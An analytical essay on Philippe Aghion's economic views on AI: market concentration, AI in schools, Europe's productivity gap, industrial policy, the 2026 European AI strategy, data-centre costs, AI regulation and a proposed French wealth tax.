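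Johnson raised this worry with Aghion, saying that the large cloud companies could become so entrenched that they stifle creative destruction. However, an incumbent that owns part of a newcomer profits when the newcomer succeeds, and so has less reason to crush it. The cloud companies also compete to supply the laboratories. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which gives it some protection against any one of them. But a supplier that is also an investor and a rival learns a lot about the newcomer's plans, and it can charge more once switching suppliers becomes difficult. For now, the dependence seems to affect who collects the innovation rents more than whether anyone innovates. Aghion's warning therefore applies much more strongly to chips and the cloud than to models.

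His own research also complicates the remedy. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), he, Howitt and three colleagues compared British industries' profit margins and patents, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition. Beyond that point, more competition discouraged lagging firms, which could expect little profit even if they caught up, and this effect outweighed firms' desire to escape their rivals.

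Most of the British industries had margins below about 15%, while Nvidia kept about 62% of its revenue as operating profit in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia's margin is so far outside the study's range that the curve cannot predict how the chip market would respond, but it gives no reason to fear too much competition in chips. AI model developers, by contrast, spend enormous sums on training while cheap rivals push prices down, and a smaller company such as France's Mistral might reasonably stop trying to build frontier models. Rules that made models even easier to copy could help users today but reduce the number of serious competitors later.

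### Schooling without AI

Aghion wants "schools without AI", where pupils learn to read, write, do sums and concentrate on a book from beginning to end. He told Johnson that this means good teachers, small classes and homework done at school. He fears that bringing AI into classrooms too early will produce a generation of "intellectually atrophied people". His argument is partly economic, since workers who lose a job to AI can retrain only if they have learned how to learn, so flexicurity depends on the schools. He added in Le Monde that French results in international tests had fallen and become more closely tied to pupils' social background.

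In Shanghai he took a milder position, asking schools to keep part of learning free of AI, screen the tools that pupils use and teach them about the risks. This is easier to reconcile with his commission's call, in its report, for everyone to become literate in AI, starting in the early years of school.

An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school supports the milder version (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Pupils practised mathematics with their usual materials, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and then took an exam without any help. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group with the usual materials, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with the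 usual materials, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

The chatbot result is what Aghion fears. Many pupils asked for the answers and did not realise that they had learned less. But the tutor prevented most of the harm, which suggests that a tool's design matters as much as whether pupils have it. The tutor did not raise exam scores either, despite the large improvement in practice.

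A trial in Nigeria was more encouraging. Martín De Simone and colleagues, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), evaluated a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used a GPT-4 chatbot, mainly to learn English, with guidance from teachers. Pupils offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

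Both studies involved teenagers who could already read and calculate. Aghion is most concerned about how children acquire those skills, so the studies support him only indirectly. Caution still seems sensible with younger children, who are less able to notice when they are relying on a tool instead of learning. His case for supervised homework is stronger than his case for a general ban, since the Turkish pupils went wrong when they could get answers on request.

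### Political power, misuse and catastrophe

Aghion spoke most fully about other dangers in the Le Monde discussion. Ferguson listed several: fake videos that nobody can tell from real ones, the use of AI in war, sudden job losses and a thousand very young billionaires in San Francisco within five years. Aghion responded most energetically to the last. He said extremely rich people might capture the government and use it to keep new talent out of their markets, and he called Elon Musk's ease in the Oval Office a foretaste of this. Besides competition policy, he recommended taxing such fortunes without driving them abroad and strictly regulating how American election campaigns are financed.

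Aghion said less about misuse. Ferguson wanted prison sentences for people who make deceptive deepfakes. Aghion replied that the law always lags behind technology and that layers of rules can become a barrier to entry, because newcomers lack the lawyers that large companies have to deal with them. He accepted that regulation was indispensable, but he again focused on the risk to competition.

Aghion came closest to discussing catastrophe when he praised the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others for looking for ways to reduce AI's worst effects. He compared their work to research on antiviral drugs and predicted that the field would flourish. Bengio also worries that people could lose control of advanced AI. Aghion did not mention that possibility, and neither the Le Monde discussion nor the Stockholm School of Economics' account of the Nobel week debate contains any statement from him about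 loss of control or a global catastrophe. Yann LeCun, one of the specialists he says he relied on in the 2024 commission, is a prominent sceptic of such fears. In *Job maker or job taker?*, an article from July 2025, Aghion wrote that the scale of AI's impact should inspire "neither excessive pessimism nor excessive optimism".

Aghion opposes slowing AI down because he thinks it will advance anyway. He told Le Monde that if Europe held it back as a precaution, development would move to countries where the dangers are greater. This is a serious objection to a European pause, but a weaker one to an agreement that included America and China. He dismissed the 2023 call for a general moratorium without discussing how one might work.

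His competition remedies may also make some of these dangers harder to manage. Open-source models help newcomers, but anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. If more laboratories were near the frontier, they would be under more pressure to release models before their rivals. Concentration is also risky, because a dominant developer's mistake affects everyone who depends on it. The balance probably differs along the value chain. Cheaper chips and easier switching between clouds would help both careful and careless developers, but a freely available model with dangerous abilities would be much harder to justify on grounds of competition.

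## What he says Europe should do

Aghion says Europe is weak in AI because it never fully switched from imitating technology to inventing it. After 1945 European countries grew fast by investing heavily and imitating American technology, but once they had nearly caught up, further growth depended on inventing their own. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Aghion cites with approval, puts EU labour productivity at 22% of the American level in 1945 and 95% in 1995. It has since fallen below 80%.

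The explanation goes back to *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006), which Aghion wrote with Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti. They argue that imitation and frontier innovation need different institutions. A country that is catching up can do well with large, established firms and banks that lend to them for the long term. Once it reaches the frontier, it has to let weak firms fail and new ones enter, but the established firms that did well under the old arrangements have the money and influence to preserve them.

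Europe still has strong basic research, but its companies concentrate on mid-level technology. In the early 2000s the biggest American spenders on research and development were car and drug companies, but by the 2020s they were digital firms. In Europe, according to Draghi's report, carmakers stayed at the top throughout.

### Krugman's objection

Paul Krugman, the 2008 Nobel laureate, argued in a series of posts in 2026 that Europe is not really falling behind. He compared output per hour using purchasing-power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which the same goods cost the same in two countries. At each year's prices, Europe roughly kept pace with America. Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano reply in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity* that this method cannot measure growth because the prices change every year.

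An example shows how much the choice of prices matters. Suppose computers and meals each cost €1 at first. Both countries then double their output of computers, and the price of a computer halves.

| | America | France |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 computers, 50 meals: €100 | 10 computers, 90 meals: €100 |
| Later year | 100 computers, 50 meals | 20 computers, 90 meals |
| Later year, at the old prices | €150 | €110 |
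| Later year, at the new prices | €100 | €100 |

At constant prices, American output has grown by 50% and French output by 10%. At current prices, the two countries' output is equal in both years. France has kept up in one sense, because French buyers also get computers at half price. Krugman's measure therefore gives some indication of what people can afford, but it doesn't show the difference in how much each country's production has grown.

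Aghion and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to France and America. After removing each country's own inflation, output per hour grew by 0.85% a year in France and 1.93% in America. When output is converted at each year's purchasing power parity (PPP), the rates are 3.75% and 3.89%, including American inflation. They add that falling computer prices only partly explain why the two methods give different results, because the methods also sample different products.

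Krugman answered that he had never called European productivity mismeasured, and he accepts that its growth has trailed America's for three decades. He and Aghion still disagree about whether this has left Europe worse off. Aghion and colleagues say the American lead in technology has raised American wages and profits, so the two continents do not share the benefits equally. Their argument about production is stronger than Krugman's, but the size of the gap is less certain. They put it at about one percentage point a year for three decades, but also at close to 18 log points (roughly 20%) by 2024, when a point a year would add up to about 30.

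The distinction matters for AI because Europe could gain a great deal from using cheap American models without making its own. Aghion's case for European AI companies depends more on who earns the rents from innovation and whether Europe can rely on access to American models.

### A bigger market and more patient money

Aghion's first proposal is a true single market. Draghi often cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of 45% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. The IMF inferred these barriers from how little European countries trade with one another, so the estimate also includes the effects of differences in language and taste, which no law could remove. Still, a start-up that wants to sell across the EU has to deal with 27 sets of company, tax and employment law, while an American one starts with a much larger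 home market.

He also wants more venture capital, and research funding that lasts long enough for risky projects. According to Draghi's report, the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States raises 52%. Nearly 30% of the start-ups founded in the EU between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

For research that is too risky for private investors, Aghion recommends agencies modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. DARPA hires managers from universities and industry for a few years and gives each a goal and a budget. These managers can fund several rival teams and drop those that make little progress. Germany and Britain already have agencies of this type, SPRIND and ARIA, but both are much smaller. The American armed forces can also become the first big customer for what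 DARPA develops, an advantage that is harder to copy.

Because the EU's 27 governments rarely agree quickly, Aghion would let a coalition of willing countries, including the United Kingdom, go ahead. Britain would bring Europe's largest venture capital market and some of its strongest AI research. But it is outside the single market, so the coalition could more easily fund joint research than give British start-ups free access to EU customers.

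### What Chinese subsidies showed

EU treaties forbid state aid that distorts competition unless the European Commission approves it. Aghion thinks the Commission has applied this rule too strictly and treated industrial policy as incompatible with competition. He favours competition-friendly industrial policy, in which the state supports a sector without favouring a single company.

His main evidence is *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), which he wrote with Jing Cai, Mathias Dewatripont and three other economists. They used data on China's medium-sized and large firms from 1998 to 2007 to study subsidies, tax holidays, low-interest loans and tariffs. State support was associated with faster productivity growth when the sector was already competitive, or when officials spread the support over many firms and favoured younger and more productive ones. In their model, firms left to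 themselves may choose different products to avoid competing. Aid for one promising sector draws them into it, and they have to innovate to stay ahead of one another.

Chinese officials did not assign this support at random, and may have spread it most widely in sectors that were already about to grow. Most of the firms were also catching up with foreign technology, the kind of growth Aghion says Europe has to leave behind. The lesson fits some parts of the AI value chain better than others. A €2 billion fund could help a hundred companies that build applications, but if training one frontier model cost €2 billion, dividing the fund among ten laboratories would not produce a frontier model.

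Looser rules could also damage the single market that Aghion wants, because rich countries can afford more aid. In January 2023, the Commission reported that Germany accounted for 53% of the aid approved since it relaxed its rules in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and France for 24%. Joint European funding would avoid this problem, but governments find it harder to agree on.

### The Transformative AI Strategy for Europe

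On 14 September 2026, a group that included Aghion published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the editorial lead. Aghion belongs to the group's Senior Expert Council, along with Acemoglu, Yoshua Bengio, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar.

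Seven research leads directed the drafting between May and September. Council members reviewed drafts and advised, and those from outside industry co-led on content. The contributors took part in a personal capacity, without funding from any company, government or EU institution. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is explicitly not a consensus document, and its listed contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so individual recommendations may not reflect Aghion's own view. He publicly supported its general message, saying that the whole EU must increase its efforts tenfold, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

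The group mainly wants Europe to have guaranteed access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time. Europe could secure this through agreements with foreign developers or by building its own models. The group covers both but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Governments may want to go further. In the *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), France and the Netherlands called for joint European action on both developing frontier models and gaining access to them.

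The best-known target is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5%. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that the group also names five things to do first. There are more than 40 recommendations in all, and trend.at picks out five, which appear to be the same ones:

- form an alliance of member states to secure supply chains
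- bring top AI expertise and technology into European institutions
- make it easier to build AI data centres
- protect critical infrastructure against threats from AI
- make Europe the world leader in technology for testing AI and keeping it secure

The alliance would use Europe's strong positions in the supply chain as leverage, mainly that of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. In principle, Europe could offer a reliable supply of these machines in return for reliable access to chips and models.

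Europe does need such a bargain. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, which Europeans lost for nearly three weeks. But the same article warns against relying on ASML, because Washington often has a say over technology that other countries develop. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, which gives America leverage too. A European embargo would also hurt ASML and reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs. The threat might work best as a deterrent, without ever being carried out. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends mapping in detail what Europe depends on others for, which would be sensible to do before making any threat.

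#### Cost and electricity

If world capacity quadrupled by 2030, Europe's would have to grow twelvefold to raise its share from 5% to 15%. Schnitzer estimates that Europe would need 45 gigawatts of additional power and around €1.3 trillion of investment. Spread over four years, that is about €325 billion a year, or 1.7% of the EU's GDP. Using that much additional power continuously would take roughly a seventh of the electricity the EU now generates.

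Current public spending is far smaller. European investment in supercomputers and "AI Factories", which give researchers and companies access to them, is expected to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*. Kapoor sees the electricity grid as the bottleneck and doubts that local communities get much in return for hosting data centres. One planned German data centre would use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ about 120 people. Kapoor wants developers to help pay for the grid and add renewable generation.

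Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, estimate that the thousands of data centre projects already planned in Europe could increase the sector's electricity use tenfold and wipe out gains from renewable energy. Developers may never build many of them, but the estimate still suggests that grid connections and clean power are scarcer in Europe than proposals for data centres.

Schnitzer says European companies cannot pay for all this and wants the EU to attract more foreign investment. That could provide the money without making Europe much more independent. If an American cloud company owns the new data centres, the US government could still pressure it, and the company would collect many of the innovation rents.

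Aghion's baseline estimate is that AI would raise productivity by about 7% over ten years. For the EU, that would be worth about €1.3 trillion a year, as much as the whole investment. Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain one-tenth as large. But most of either gain would come from using AI, and European firms can use models that run in the United States. The case for spending so much therefore depends on how likely Europe is to lose access to those models, and on how much of the new capacity Europeans would control.

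The Commission has nevertheless adopted the same target. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented the plan on 30 November, according to Cuomo's *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026). Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

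#### Safety, and what the group left out

*Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität* gives more weight to catastrophic risks than Aghion usually does in interviews. It lists cyber and biological attacks carried out with AI, and loss of control over AI systems, as threats to Europe. It recommends building technical expertise in governments and EU institutions, strengthening infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. Selling its testing technology worldwide would also give Europe a business in which trust matters as much as computing power.

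The weekend before they published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Europe could still build data centres under an agreed slowdown, since they can run existing models as well as train new ones. But a race to triple Europe's share would make it harder to persuade others to slow down.

The group's scope excluded several subjects that Aghion cares about most: how to help firms adopt AI, how to distribute the gains and how AI affects education. His growth forecast depends on adoption, and he relies on flexicurity and good schools to protect workers, so the strategy covers only part of his programme.

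### Regulated, "but not too much"

Aghion wants AI regulated "but not too much", and he wants parts of the EU's AI Act revised so that it does not keep out new firms. The act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses and requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, to manage risks, keep detailed technical records and allow for human oversight. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it weighs more on small firms. A cost of €200,000 is 20% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that earns €1 billion.

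An EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. It also bans apps that create fake nude images of people. The delay gives small firms more time but does little to reduce their eventual compliance costs, which are Aghion's main concern.

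The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lags mainly because of its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent, not because of regulation. Europe had fallen behind in software and the internet long before the AI Act became law in 2024, which supports her argument. American companies, too, have to obey the act when they sell in Europe.

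Aghion's research suggests that regulation does some harm. He, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour rules that apply once a firm has 50 employees in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). They found that firms just below the threshold innovated less, apparently because growing would bring extra costs, and they estimate that the rules reduce total innovation by 5 to 6%. That is a good reason to design the AI Act carefully, but an effect of that size would not explain why Europe has so few large AI companies. The rest of Aghion's programme suggests that he, too, thinks the market and finance matter more.

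### Would a wealth tax destroy Mistral?

Aghion says a wealth tax proposed by the French economist Gabriel Zucman would destroy Mistral, France's leading AI developer. Under the proposal, people with more than €100 million would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Their income tax and other personal taxes would count towards the 2%. The National Assembly rejected the idea in October 2025, but it remains popular on the French left.

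Aghion worries that the founders are rich only on paper. A founder with shares worth €1 billion might owe nearly €20 million a year in tax while living on a salary, because a young company still investing heavily pays no dividends. The founder would have to sell shares every year, perhaps to foreign investors, or leave France. Zucman answers that founders without enough cash could pay the tax in shares.

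That answer deals with the shortage of cash, and the remaining cost looks too small to destroy a company. A founder who owned 10% of Mistral and paid the tax entirely in shares would still own about 8.2% after ten years. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, existing owners' stakes shrank by about 14.5%, as much as the tax would reduce them in nearly eight years.

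The tax would still weaken the incentive to innovate. In Aghion's 1992 model, a 2% annual tax on the value of an innovator's position works like raising the interest rate by two percentage points. With one innovation a decade and interest at 5%, the position would be worth 5.9 years of profit instead of 6.7, or about 12% less. Only founders who become extremely rich would pay the tax, but they may be the ones investors most want to keep in France. Aghion has a reasonable argument that the tax could discourage some founders or drive them abroad, but "destroy" overstates it.

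### The appeal in Brussels

Euronews reported on 16 November 2026 that Aghion had urged the EU to encourage new players in the AI market, ease its restrictions on state aid and strengthen protection for workers whose jobs technology disrupts. The Commission can do much of the first two because it enforces EU competition law and decides which state aid to allow, but national governments mainly set unemployment benefits and dismissal rules. The Commission could therefore speed up creative destruction years before most member states have anything like Danish flexicurity.
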